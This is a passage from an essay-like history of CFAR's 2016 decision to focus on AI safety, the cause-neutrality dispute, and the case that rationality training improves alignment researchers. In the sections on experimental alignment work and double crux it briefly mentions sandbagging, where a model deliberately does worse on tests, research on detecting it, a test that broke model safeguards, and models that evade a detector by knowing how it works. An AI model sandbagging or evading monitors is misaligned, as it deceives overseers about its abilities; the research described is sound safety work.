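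MIRI could have reduced the conflict by keeping anyone who had helped a guest with personal problems out of the discussion about hiring that guest. Arthur suggested a clearer warning or an answer before the workshop. An earlier answer would have defeated much of MIRI's purpose, because the staff wanted to see how people thought over several days rather than in an interview of an hour or two. CFAR counted MIRI's "greater familiarity with candidates" among the benefits of AIRCS and hoped it was raising the quality of the people MIRI hired. The staff gained some of that familiarity from conversations in which they were trying to help. Salamon told Arthur that job applications are perhaps always a little awkward, and that she and her colleagues were making small adjustments in response to comments like his. The workshops stopped within a few months.

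## The December 2016 decision to focus on AI safety

CFAR changed its stated purpose in December 2016, a little over a year before AIRCS began. In three posts between 3 and 12 December, Anna Salamon told its supporters that CFAR would concentrate on people working on AI safety and existential risk. The posts started a dispute over cause neutrality, which means teaching reasoning without favouring any one problem people might apply it to.

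Some of CFAR's programmes had already favoured AI safety before then, though its stated mission was still general. It ran the first summer fellows programme for MIRI in July 2015, and Timelines lists a grant from about the same time to fund a CFAR workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students".

### The mission in January 2016

In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, posted on 2 January, Salamon (2016) wrote that CFAR wanted to improve the thinking of "those who are most likely to actually usefully impact the world", through whichever causes were most important. Many of the staff suspected that AI was such a cause, so they were focusing partly on finding talent for the field. Salamon also favoured this focus because it was easier to check whether the summer fellows programme had helped AI safety research than whether a workshop had been good for the world in general. But she wanted CFAR to keep following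 the evidence about which causes mattered, and not to "propagandize for particular pre-set answers".

CFAR had recently split its staff into two teams, Core and Labs. Core served a wider public and was to expand the workshops, which would improve CFAR's finances and let many more people train. Labs worked with fewer people, mainly those in a position to affect existential risk, and tried to find out whether the training helped them do so. AI was therefore already a high priority for Labs.

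Gleb Tsipursky, a monthly donor who ran another organisation promoting rationality, asked about training future politicians and officials, who might one day make policy on AI and on nearer dangers such as nuclear war. Salamon liked the idea but thought that science and mathematics students were easier for CFAR to reach. She amended her definition in reply, saying that CFAR was looking for people with a high product of how much good they would do if they thought well and how easily CFAR could help them to think well. CFAR still welcomed aspiring politicians and had found financial aid for several. This test could in principle favour any cause, although its second factor already favoured the kind of person MIRI hoped to hire.

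### The announcement of 3 December

Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, wrote that CFAR's staff had spent several months working towards "a simple clear mission and an organization that actually works". She compared the change to the one MIRI went through under Luke Muehlhauser, when a simple structure replaced chaos. She wrote that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and believed that the field suffered more from poor collective thinking than from a shortage of supporters. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, alone and together, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk".

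Salamon named three groups who she believed could do the most for humanity's chances of survival per dollar CFAR spent. The first was graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about AI safety and wanted to think better. The second was students and others in effective altruism who were choosing careers. The third was "rationality geeks", people seriously trying to understand how thinking works and how to make it work on a subject as confusing as AI safety. She added that CFAR had already "been focusing on them", and had been planning partly by working backwards from AI safety since before the subject became fashionable.

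Salamon said CFAR would spread general thinking skills instead of campaigning for its current views about AI. She called this "Brier-boosting", a pun on the Brier score, which measures forecasting accuracy. In a footnote, she explained that "we believe" described how the organisation was planning and acting, and that individual staff members might disagree. She thought people trying to build an art of rationality had to be free to believe whatever the evidence led them to, but outsiders still needed to be able to predict what the organisation would do.

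Salamon announced the change before giving most of the reasons for it. She said that a later post would discuss its causes and "the extent to which it is in fact a change". One reader, Elo, was annoyed at having to wait. Another, oge, asked why CFAR had picked AI over dangers such as totalitarian government or nuclear war, and Salamon replied that she was working on a post about it.

CFAR held an open house the same evening, and after talking to the visitors Salamon added a clarification. She wrote that although CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety", it would still invest in the wider community of people interested in rationality. If it had the money, it would also run exploratory workshops to fill gaps in its methods, and only some of these would be planned with AI safety in mind.

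The added clarification caused more confusion. One reader, commenting under *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, had noticed that the original post never quite said that AI safety was the new focus, but the clarification did. He would have been much happier with an organisation that promoted rationality in general and had one project on AI, even if its activities for the next few years looked the same. Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and deleted the clarification. Another reader realised only then that they had misread the title as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety".

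### What changed and what continued

In January CFAR's staff were looking for anyone who might do a lot of good and whom they could easily teach, with AI as the leading example. After the December decision they looked for people who worked, or might work, on existential risk, and especially on AI. Salamon wrote in her post of 12 December that the staff would start from AI safety and ask who could do more for it with stronger rationality skills and could learn those skills from CFAR. The staff accordingly put more emphasis on programmes aimed at particular groups.

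The public workshops continued. A reader, orthonormal, worried that CFAR would drop them and hoped that someone else would then teach the general educated public. Salamon replied that they would go on "at least for now, with less direct focus", and that she expected staff to spend about as much time developing them as before. She said CFAR valued an independent rationality community, because having varied people do varied things improves the art and "increases its integrity", and that it still depended on the workshops for part of its operating budget. She also said that CFAR was setting up instructor training for others who wanted to teach, and had long encouraged its alumni to run their own events.

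A participant at a mainline workshop in 2017 could therefore have had much the same week as one in 2015, but her fee now helped fund an organisation whose declared aim was AI safety.

The arrangement was still in place in December 2019, when the staff invited questions from the public in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019). The topics they suggested included why they did so much recruiting and education for AI alignment research, why they "wouldn't be happy doing only that", and whether CFAR should have a less general name.

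### The mission statement and Salamon's formula

CFAR published its new mission statement on its website on 10 December. According to the statement, CFAR trained a few people whom its staff considered "in an unusually good position" to do good. In the discussion under *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016), one reader asked whether there was any evidence that these people were better placed to do good than equally intelligent people from rich countries. The question was fair because the case for training a few people intensively depends on choosing the right ones.

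Several readers had trouble understanding the statement. One listed phrases from its first few paragraphs that he thought would put newcomers off, including "original seeing", "thinker/doer" and "know the right passwords". The page linked some of these to explanations, but he thought this still left the reader with a lot of work. Another pointed out that the statement didn't define "existential risk" or "AI safety", and Salamon promised to add links. A third found the document interesting but thought it read more like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity" than a mission statement, and asked for a concise version.

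On 16 December, Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) posted *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* on Arbital, a website where people could discuss a claim and say whether they agreed with it. The claim was that CFAR had been cause-neutral but had now revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon did not want to call this true or false, and wished for "a wrong question button". Her own formula for CFAR's purpose was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", which she called "totally different". She admitted that she had not worked out how to explain this clearly, and asked for help.

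The formula sounds contradictory, because doing something for the sake of existential risk seems to rule out doing it for its own sake. Salamon's other posts suggest a way to read it. She regarded making AI safe as a research problem that nobody yet knew how to solve. If she was right, a method of reasoning designed to bring people round to CFAR's current opinions would be of little use, and only a method that helped people find the truth could contribute. The staff would have to develop such a method with open curiosity, following questions that had no obvious connection with AI. In the clarification she later deleted, Salamon said that play helps to generate a full art of rationality. Similarly, a government might fund pure mathematics because useful technology tends to come out of it, and still want the mathematicians to work on whatever interests them.

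On this reading the formula is consistent, but it doesn't settle many practical questions. Suppose CFAR could give the last place at a workshop to either a machine-learning student or a brilliant chemist who has no interest in AI but whose way of thinking could teach the instructors something new. Concern for existential risk seems to favour the student, and rationality for its own sake favours the chemist. But a better art of rationality is supposed to reduce existential risk too, so the chemist might be the right choice on both counts. The formula permits either decision, so outsiders could not work out from it alone what CFAR would do differently.

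### Which parts of neutrality CFAR kept

Many people told Salamon that they disliked the new mission, including several who thought AI safety "incredibly important". They wanted CFAR to remain neutral so that it could attract a wider variety of people, some of whom might be wary of an explicit focus on AI. Salamon (2016) replied on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, separating what people might want from cause neutrality into things CFAR could offer and things it couldn't.

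She promised that CFAR's staff would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if the staff thought that some of it was misleading or might lead students to the "wrong" conclusion. The staff would introduce students to skilled thinkers they would want to talk to, whatever those thinkers believed, and let the students' own arguments develop in either direction. They would treat students as the students would wish, given the beliefs and values they arrived with, and would avoid any method that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

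One reader did not understand CFAR's promise about information, and another explained it with an example. Alice believes in high taxes and a strong welfare state, and Bob, a libertarian, asks her what she knows about a policy question. She could give him only the evidence for her own side, everything relevant she knows, or whatever somebody with his views would find credible. The second reader said CFAR was promising to do one of the last two. The reply was that CFAR would "seriously attempt this, at least".

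The promise about methods is demanding because it rules out any technique that depends on keeping students uninformed, as manipulation usually does. It also raises a difficulty for AIRCS, which CFAR and MIRI started fourteen months later. The staff did not hide from Arthur that they were assessing him, but knowing this made their methods work less well on him.

Salamon also listed parts of neutrality that CFAR could not or would not offer. For example, it would not give every use of rationality equal weight or aim its workshops evenly at everybody. She wrote that CFAR was too small to pursue every opportunity without spreading itself too thin and missing the most useful ones. A critic of the mission statement disagreed. He said it compared CFAR to a driver who has chosen a direction and should not slow down just because she is unsure of it. He accepted this for a driver, who can't go two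 ways at once, but thought CFAR could go in at least nine directions if it wanted to. They disagreed partly about how much a small staff could manage, which Salamon knew much better than he did. Her argument supports choosing some priority, but it does not by itself show that the priority should be AI.

Salamon stayed neutral towards the people in the room, but not when deciding whom to invite and what to work on. One reader felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR was taking integrity seriously and being open about its goals. Another thought it would clearly be a bad idea for staff to pretend they had no opinions, or for an organisation to hide its own, but he still advised CFAR to take as few official positions as it could.

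### Would a favoured conclusion distort the methods?

The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps, in 2011. He argued that cause neutrality protected CFAR's methods, which were still young. If CFAR officially considered AI risk the most important cause, and its staff spent their working hours and most of their social lives with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover, promote and discuss only the methods that supported that view. Students would then learn the best tools for getting people to care about AI risk, which might not be the best tools for thinking. He added that even perfectly honest staff could miss something, because people who worry about AI may tend to think alike in certain ways, and a group made up only of such people would have no one else to learn from.

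He thought a series of seminars for AI researchers could be valuable, but he objected to CFAR going from partial to complete specialisation. If CFAR ran four seminars a quarter, two of them for the general public, he expected that giving those two to AI researchers as well would bring a modest gain, outweighed by the loss of new methods. He thought the move might even increase the risk from AI.

Salamon's promises about students do not really meet this objection. An instructor can give a student every relevant fact and still teach methods that a narrow group happened to like. Her earlier reply to orthonormal comes closer, because she said there that CFAR wanted an independent community partly for the sake of the art's integrity. The exploratory workshops served the same purpose. How well this would protect the methods depended on how many such workshops CFAR held and who came, and she had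 promised them only if funds allowed.

Another reader replied to the lawyer that counting seminars missed most of the benefit. He argued that people in a group can make plans that rely on one another if they are all dedicated to AI safety and all know this about each other, but that they can't do this if CFAR presents itself as more or less neutral. Dropping neutrality would also show how seriously CFAR took the cause, which he said might persuade others to take it seriously too. The benefit was hard to measure, but he was sceptical of anyone who felt sure it was small.

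He was probably right that people who share a goal can coordinate more easily. But a shared goal also makes the lawyer's worry more serious. When a group's plans depend on everyone's commitment to AI safety, a member who begins to doubt that AI is so dangerous has more to lose by saying so. CFAR wanted its students to be free to conclude that AI is not so dangerous.

The lawyer also thought AI was a bad subject for testing methods of reasoning. People who work on global warming can check the average temperature, and people who have spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead know they are failing. Nobody could tell in the same way whether CFAR was reducing the risk from AI. In January Salamon had given ease of measurement as a reason for AI work. Both had a point, because they were measuring different things. CFAR could count the people who took jobs in alignment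 research or ask whether they had produced papers, but neither would show whether the world had become safer.

Disappointment lay behind these arguments. The lawyer had hoped in 2011 that clear thinking would produce rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would then attract more people and money to the project. Five years later he saw some happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes that would not know if they had succeeded until it was too late. Another commenter, who like the lawyer offered only his own impressions, thought that much of the concern was fair but that the lawyer had played down what the research institutes and the wider community had done. He credited the rationalist community with helping to create several startups, and said that CFAR alumni and volunteers had made possible the conference that led Elon Musk to pledge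 $10 million to AI safety.

### Distance from MIRI and the image of AI safety

A guest at that year's May workshop, who had really enjoyed it, commented on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that she had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate" (the two shared staff and an office). She supported rationality completely but was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, and she doubted that she was the only one.

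She was also uncomfortable being associated with AI safety, which she said had a "huge image problem". When she told people she knew rationalists, the reaction she most feared was "oh, the basilisk people?" This refers to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Outsiders have often used it to mock the site.

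Salamon's post of 12 December offered guests like her fair treatment, including access to thinkers who disagreed with CFAR about AI. That would have helped with her scepticism, since she was open to persuasion. But even with fair treatment, she could no longer tell her friends that CFAR was a general organisation that happened to share an office with MIRI.

In the discussion of Zolayvar's claim, Timothy Chu said that he thought a focus on AI risk was worth trying and that the main danger was to CFAR's brand. If the association proved toxic, he suggested, the same people could start a new programme under another name, and the public might not remember or care that it had been CFAR. This might have rescued the staff's work, but it fits poorly with Salamon's wish to be open about CFAR's goals, because it relies on people not making the connection.

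### Donors and recruits

Two donors objected to the decision in comments under *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. The lawyer said he would probably end his annual gifts. The other had already stopped donating, and said he had given less than he might have because CFAR seemed biased towards certain causes. Now that CFAR had admitted this, he would not give it "even 1 cent", but he promised to support a neutral organisation more generously if someone founded one. A third commenter liked the new focus and intended to keep donating. Both objectors described their donations as modest, so their withdrawal was more a sign of lost goodwill than a threat to CFAR's budget.

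Another commenter expected the change to make recruiting harder. He thought CFAR had played a very important part in drawing people to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he summed up its appeal as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk). One person replied that attracting fewer people would be fine, and arguably better, if they were more relevant to AI safety. A different commenter added that reducing existential risk now mattered more than the community's growth.

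The first of these replies works only if CFAR can tell in advance who is relevant. CFAR would lose people who came to fix a problem in their own lives and became interested in AI afterwards, and nobody could have selected for them. Supporters of AI safety who wanted CFAR to stay neutral for this reason argued that neutrality would bring in people who might otherwise stay away. But if CFAR's real priority was AI, appearing neutral could attract these people only while they did not know about that priority. Salamon had promised in the same post to avoid methods that depend on people not knowing how they work, and she could hardly have exempted CFAR's own mission.

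### Two organisations, and a change of president

The reader who had objected to the framing proposed that CFAR continue with general rationality and keep its name, while a new organisation worked on reasoning about AI. He compared this with Open Philanthropy, which had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell without changing GiveWell's direction. He was partly concerned about appearances. Even if the staff taught rationality for its own sake, outsiders might suspect a hidden purpose in classes run by an AI safety organisation, and some would stay away.

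Salamon replied that the idea was interesting, but she guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good independent rationality organisation in CFAR's place. The reader guessed that there was, and that even if there wasn't yet, there would be within a few years. He also thought that splitting might be easier early than late. Salamon knew more about CFAR's finances and staff, but his point about appearances still stood, because a shortage of money does not make outsiders less suspicious.

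CFAR's leadership changed at about the same time. Julia Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon replaced her, according to the EA Forum entry on CFAR. Both were among the people most closely identified with CFAR's founding, and Galef was now starting something of her own. Pete Michaud, who had joined the staff during the reorganisation into Core and Labs, became executive director.

Galef and Valentine Smith had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation, and Salamon wrote in a footnote to the 12 December post that she had "goofed this up". She thought that most failures of integrity come from poor planning, as when someone promises to finish a project by Tuesday and then doesn't. She thought her own mistakes were mostly of that kind, and expected to do better with a simpler mission.

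Others were less charitable. One person asked under the announcement whether CFAR was admitting that it could only help with AI safety. Another suggested that this had been "their endgame all along", and that CFAR had now gathered people who liked the organisation. The documents from 2011 and 2012 partly support him, since MIRI openly expected the new organisation to bring recruits and money to its cause, but they do not show that all the founders shared such a plan. By Salamon's account, two of the four had wanted something else, so the ambiguity misled people inside CFAR as well as its guests.

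The footnote describes what Galef wanted in 2012 and gives no reason for her departure as president in 2016, so it doesn't show that she left because of the new focus. Her new project also began on good terms with CFAR. Salamon told the reader who wanted two organisations that Galef would soon launch a small spin-off called Convergence. It would run double crux conversations between effective altruists and sympathetic people in fields such as technology and academia. In these conversations, two people look for a belief that would change both their minds if it proved false. Convergence would operate under CFAR for the time being, but would "not have opinions on AI". The reader welcomed this, though he thought Convergence's purpose was too specialised to remove most of his concerns.

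## The argument that rationality training makes better alignment researchers

Salamon wanted CFAR to focus on AI safety because she believed that people who reasoned better would do better alignment research. She and Yudkowsky gave their reasons in separate posts over about a decade, and these reasons can be arranged into an argument with five premises.

1. Alignment research gets little correction from experiment. Salamon wrote in December 2019 that the further people extrapolate, the less they can lean on accepted wisdom or on data that shows them their mistakes, and the more they need reasoning.
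2. Progress therefore depends on researchers' judgement about which ideas deserve their time. Yudkowsky argued in *Einstein’s Speed*, one of the Sequences, that all scientists need such judgement before a decisive experiment.
3. People can learn better judgement. Salamon defended this claim in January 2016, in her post on CFAR's mission.
4. A workshop of a few days can teach it. Salamon defended the format in the comments under the same post.
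5. The improvement carries over into research. Salamon expected that more thoughtful recruits at MIRI would improve the culture of the field, and with it the research of later years.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each later one an 80 per cent chance if those before it are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. If the argument failed, CFAR could still have helped AI safety in another way, such as by finding good recruits.

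### How much experiments can correct

MIRI's early work fits the description of a field without feedback. A mathematician who proposed a new scoring rule for a system with an off switch could check the proof, but had no such system to test the rule on.

Much alignment work now consists of experiments on large language models. Some of it concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A researcher can train a model to sandbag and then see whether a colleague's method detects it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in late 2025 in *From Discovery to Deployment* that the most promising technique was to retrain the model to answer correctly, but that more robust methods were still needed. More than 300 researchers attended its alignment workshop in San Diego that December, where topics included the reliability of such evaluations. In July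 2026 FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and broke two of them for less than $300 each, while the other two held.

The premise is therefore out of date as a description of the whole field. A defender can still make the narrower claim that nobody can yet experiment on a system far more capable than its makers. MIRI thinks people might have no chance to correct a failure in such a system. A detection method could succeed on every model available today and fail on the first model capable of evading it. This is a serious reply, but it applies to the step from today's models to future ones. Alignment researchers can now test much of their daily work on a computer and get results within days or weeks.

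### Choosing what to test

Scientists who rely on experiments still need judgement to decide which ideas to test. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines a scientist who notices a strong mathematical pattern in the results of earlier experiments. The pattern has not yet predicted anything new, so it does not count as scientifically confirmed. The scientist still has to decide whether it is worth testing, and no public authority tells scientists how to make that decision.

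Yudkowsky makes the related point in *Faster Than Science* that experiments test ideas but don't supply them, so science would stop if people had no new ideas to test. Scientists often have to find the right theory among a vast number of possible ones. Picking one out of a million equally likely theories takes about twenty yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. An experiment that decides between the last two theories provides only one of those answers, and the scientist must get the other nineteen from existing evidence and careful thought.

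This holds for experimental alignment research as much as for physics. But researchers also learn judgement by running experiments. A researcher who finds out within three weeks that an idea is poor can try more than a dozen ideas in a year, with a supervisor to comment on each choice. This is good on-the-job training in choosing ideas. The growth of experimental work therefore weakens the case for a separate course in judgement, even though researchers need judgement as much as before. CFAR's case is stronger for people who may not find out for ten years that an idea has failed.

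### Whether people can learn judgement

Salamon began with kinds of thinking that people plainly learn. Mathematics students acquire what mathematicians call maturity, which is different from knowing particular theorems, and programmers find their eighth language much easier to learn than their first. She admitted it was less obvious whether "sanity skill", her name for the ability to reach true beliefs in confusing areas, could grow in the same way.

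Her evidence was partly personal. She felt reading the Sequences had given her some of this skill, and spending time with Yudkowsky and a few others had given her more. She had also noticed that several successful people, including the physicist Richard Feynman and the investor Charlie Munger, gave similar advice. The Sequences overlapped with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting training, which she thought worked. CFAR's workshops overlapped with typical business-school courses, although the staff had not known this when they drafted their first classes.

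Tetlock's training is the best of this evidence, since it concerns judgement across many subjects and he could check people's forecasts against events. Munger's success is weaker evidence, because nobody collects the advice of people who thought like him and lost their money. Mathematical maturity is weaker too, because it takes years to develop and students do so by solving problems with answers they can check. This need for feedback is a difficulty for the whole argument. Researchers need good judgement more when their field gives them less feedback, but that also makes judgement harder to teach and the results of the teaching harder to measure.

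Alyssa Vance, a reader who mostly agreed with the post, asked for examples of problems CFAR's students had solved. She compared them to mathematics students, who first solve practice problems, then help a professor with real ones, and may eventually solve something important. Similarly, she said, a teacher of bridge-building should be able to point to models made of sticks and, with luck, a few real bridges. Salamon listed practice problems, such as estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting over the next year, and small real ones, such as discovering why one avoids a certain task at work. For larger problems she had "not much to point to as yet". Some alumni were running startups or doing research at MIRI and elsewhere, but she knew of no notable discoveries.

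CFAR was less than four years old, so this hardly refuted the argument. Another reader's comment is a bigger problem, because the argument depends mainly on training helping researchers form truer beliefs. He said he had learned useful things from the Sequences and CFAR's training, but almost all of them had helped him get things done instead.

### Brier-boosting and signal-boosting

Salamon's slogan of December 2016, "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting", equated better judgement with accuracy. Brier-boosting means helping people make more accurate predictions, even if they end up disagreeing with CFAR. Signal-boosting is internet slang for repeating a message so that more people see it. Salamon acknowledged that she and her colleagues were tempted to get everyone to adopt their views on AI strategy, since they thought they were right. She rejected this because nobody yet knew how to make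 AI safe.

The Brier score measures this for forecasts expressed as probabilities. It is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all of a person's forecasts, where *p* is the probability the person gave to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

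People cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating their confidence. If someone believes an event is 70 per cent likely and gives 0.7 as the forecast, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be 90 per cent sure, her expected score worsens to 0.25, because the penalty when she is wrong is so large.

The commenter Jonah Sinick pointed out that, taken literally, boosting a Brier score makes a forecaster worse, since lower scores are better. His more substantial objection concerned small probabilities. Suppose an event happens to which four people had given chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001. The forecast of 0.4 was only slightly worse than 0.5, while one in a million was far worse than one in a hundred. Yet the first two Brier scores differ by 0.11 and the last two by only 0.02. Sinick preferred the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster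 by −ln *p* when the event happens. It gives differences of about 0.2 and 9.2, much closer to what one would expect. This matters for existential risk, where people may disagree about whether a disaster has one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

Salamon told another commenter that the name was "just a pun" and that she had not meant to endorse the Brier score in particular. But any such score requires events whose outcomes people can check. Researchers can score a forecast about whether an experiment will work, but they cannot score one about how a superintelligent system would behave until such a system exists, and MIRI fears that would be too late.

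A focus on accuracy also neglects coming up with new ideas. In a comment on the December announcement, Vance guessed that CFAR would be more effective if it worked harder on generating hypotheses. A friend of hers had proposed founding a country in Antarctica by hauling in nuclear power plants and melting the ice with heaters. She thought the idea was stupid, because the warm air would rise and draw in more cold air. But about six months later, the friend came up with a profitable business plan and carried it out. She doubted that most people around CFAR would have thought of the Antarctic scheme, since they had not practised that kind of thinking. Another commenter added that LessWrong's harshness towards bad posts made people afraid to share new ideas, most of which are bound to be bad at first.

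Yudkowsky's own account of science, in which new ideas are indispensable, supports the objection. A person could forecast the result of every experiment her colleagues proposed, score close to 0, and never propose one herself. She would be useful to a laboratory, but she would not have found a solution to the off-switch problem, for which nobody has a list of candidate answers.

Salamon had seen part of this danger eleven months earlier. In her January post, she warned that teaching only exercises like Tetlock's would produce people who could find flaws in other people's statements but were not creative. She wanted CFAR to teach something broader, including energy, social skill and attention to one's own motives. When Vance raised the matter in December, she replied that it was an interesting idea and she would consider it.

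### Whether a few days are enough

A reader of the January post asked in the comments why LessWrong's users supported an organisation that taught mainly through crash courses, when they often recommended spreading practice over weeks because people remember more that way. He suspected that CFAR had not looked at the research, or that it had an undisclosed purpose besides spreading rationality.

Salamon replied that the staff had tried one-hour and three-hour classes, single-day events, and multi-day courses where people went home at night. They held their first residential workshop after six months of this. When CFAR asked guests to rate how glad they were that they had come, on a scale of 0 to 10, those at residential events were much more likely to give high marks. The staff also thought guests took in the material more deeply when they had set aside their ordinary commitments and email.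 Conversations became more honest as the days went on, and guests began to question whether they wanted to stay in careers where they had felt stuck.

The comparison between formats was worth making, but guests could be glad they came because they enjoyed themselves, whether or not they learned to reason. The staff's impression that guests absorbed more is better evidence, though the staff had designed the workshops and wanted them to work more than anyone else did.

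In another reply, Salamon pointed out that CFAR followed the workshop with emails, group calls and individual sessions, and that many guests went on to weekly practice meetings and annual reunions with other alumni. By 2019 many participants in the AI programmes were attending several workshops, with some months of ordinary life between them. This is much closer than a single workshop to how people learn a language or an instrument. It also means that the supposed training was a few days' teaching followed by membership of a community that had opinions about AI. Anyone who measured the combined effect would find it hard to say how much came from the classes.

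### From the workshop to research

A person who reasons better after a workshop may not do better research. Salamon used an example about sweeping floors to explain how the two are connected. To sweep one floor, it is best to hire somebody who already sweeps well. For 250 floors, it is better to hire an energetic person who will notice what is going wrong and become more efficient. For 10²⁵ floors, skill with a broom is not enough. If the task is possible at all, someone will have to use science or politics to invent a method that sounds crazy, and will need accurate beliefs to tell a workable method from a hopeless one. She thought AI risk resembled the last case, and that researchers would have to go through many wrong guesses without getting stuck in dead ends or in the prejudices of their society.

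Ben Pace agreed that the enormous task would need very new ideas. He asked for a concrete example of how rationality skills came into it, and asked how improving those skills would let someone solve it. He got no reply in the thread. His questions matter because the example shows that ordinary competence is not enough, without showing that CFAR's techniques supply what is missing. Someone might use Murphyjitsu to discover in one evening that a research plan will probably fail, and save herself a year. But she could do this only if she had some experience of similar research for her inner simulator to draw on, and she would have gained that experience elsewhere.

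In 2019 Salamon suggested a more modest benefit. In her experience, people who began to take seriously a future transformed by advanced AI often found it more disorienting than losing a childhood religion. Some wondered whether they were still allowed to spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary morality still applied when the stakes were so high. She wanted CFAR to help them keep their common sense. This could improve research without making anyone a better reasoner in general, because a researcher too frightened to enjoy a day at the beach with friends may well do worse work. Measuring the benefit would mean checking whether people were still working steadily some years later, since a test of reasoning wouldn't detect it.

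### Double crux

Double crux is the technique that most clearly applies to research, because research groups choose their projects partly by arguing about them. In *Double Crux*, Sabien starts by observing that two people who disagree usually argue about their conclusions and try to win. Someone who wants to win has a reason to hide which of her arguments matters most, since her opponent would attack it. If both people want the truth, they can save time by telling each other which of their arguments matter most.

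A crux is a belief that would change a person's mind about the main question if it proved false. When two people disagree about statement A, a double crux is another statement, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. In Sabien's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms agree that schools should have them if they prevent bullying and should not otherwise. Even if they still disagree about bullying, they have succeeded because they have found a question that research can answer.

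Sabien gives five steps. Imagine that Ruth and Ivan run a small alignment group that has just hired a researcher for six months.

1. *Find a disagreement.* Ruth thinks the group should do experiments on current models. Ivan thinks it should work on theory.
2. *Make it concrete.* "Experiments or theory?" is too vague to settle, so they ask what the new researcher should do. Ruth wants her to build a detector for sandbagging, and Ivan wants her to work on the off-switch problem.
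3. *Look for a double crux.* Each writes a list of reasons and asks which of them would change the decision. Ruth has written that experiments are easier to publish, but she would want the detector even if no journal took it, so she crosses this out. What she really relies on is that a detector built with today's models will still work on more capable ones. Ivan expects that it won't. If he turned out to be wrong, he would choose the detector too.
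4. *Check it against intuition.* Ivan imagines that the detector has worked on a larger model, and notices that he still feels reluctant. He realises that he is worried about models that know how the detector works. Ruth agrees that this matters, and they add it to the statement.
5. *Repeat.* They go round again until they reach something they can test. The researcher will spend two weeks building a crude detector with a small model. She will then try it, unchanged, on a larger model that a colleague has trained to sandbag and supplied with a description of the detector. If it catches at least eight cases in ten, she will spend the remaining time on the detector. Otherwise she will work on the off switch.

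Ruth and Ivan still disagree. She gives the detector a 70 per cent chance of passing, and he gives it 20 per cent. If it passes, her Brier score for that forecast will be 0.09 and his will be 0.64. But their argument, which could have gone on for years, will now end in a fortnight, and both have promised to act on the result.

The method works so well here because their cruxes concerned the same thing and they could test it easily. If Ivan's crux had been that people will never be able to correct a mind much more capable than their own, a two-week trial would not have helped. Some people also hold a view for many modest reasons and would keep it if they lost any one of them. Sabien acknowledges that people may check a crux and find their opinion unchanged, but he thinks they will at least understand each other better.

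A reader of the chapter objected that double crux directs attention to what the two people already believe. He had watched several rationalists use it to discuss whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, although none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own minds for a testable belief when they should have opened a textbook. Similarly, Ruth and Ivan might spend an afternoon on their cruxes without finding out that somebody had already run their experiment. This risk was smaller when alignment had few results to look up, and it grows with the experimental literature. Double crux also only helps people choose between the options they already have. If both of their projects are poor, Ruth and Ivan need the sort of invention that Vance found lacking.

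Double crux draws partly on Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Real people do not meet those conditions. Sabien acknowledges that extending the method to every kind of disagreement is based on informal theories, with some early success but no formal study. A fair trial would ask research groups to settle some choices by double crux and others by ordinary discussion, and later compare how the projects turned out.

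### Training, finding and persuading

Suppose a programmer attends a workshop and goes on to do good work at MIRI. The workshop may have improved her thinking. It may have taught her nothing and only let MIRI see how able she already was. Or she may already have been someone MIRI would hire, and the workshop convinced her to make AI risk her career. CFAR's supporters could count her as a success in all three cases, but only the first would support the argument that rationality training makes better alignment researchers.

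Showing that training improves researchers would require a comparison with similar people who did not get it. CFAR could take forty qualified applicants, randomly choose twenty to attend a workshop, and have experts judge everyone's research two years later without knowing who had attended. Forecasting scores from before and after the workshop would also help if both groups took the same tests. Testimonials would not be enough, and neither would the later success of alumni, because CFAR chose participants partly for their promise.

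Showing that workshops find able people requires different evidence. At the end of a workshop, the staff could write down which guests they expected to become good researchers, and some years later compare their predictions with ones based only on a programming test and an interview. If the workshop predictions were more accurate, the workshops would be a good way of finding people, even if no guest had learned anything. CFAR seems to have put a lot of effort into finding such people. Salamon recalled for CFAR in 2025 that she had mostly judged guests by whether they might do good work on AI safety, which meant mathematical or programming ability and a way of thinking like MIRI's, or by whether they might donate or help build the community. Selecting people who already think in a certain way can make a course look effective when it is not.

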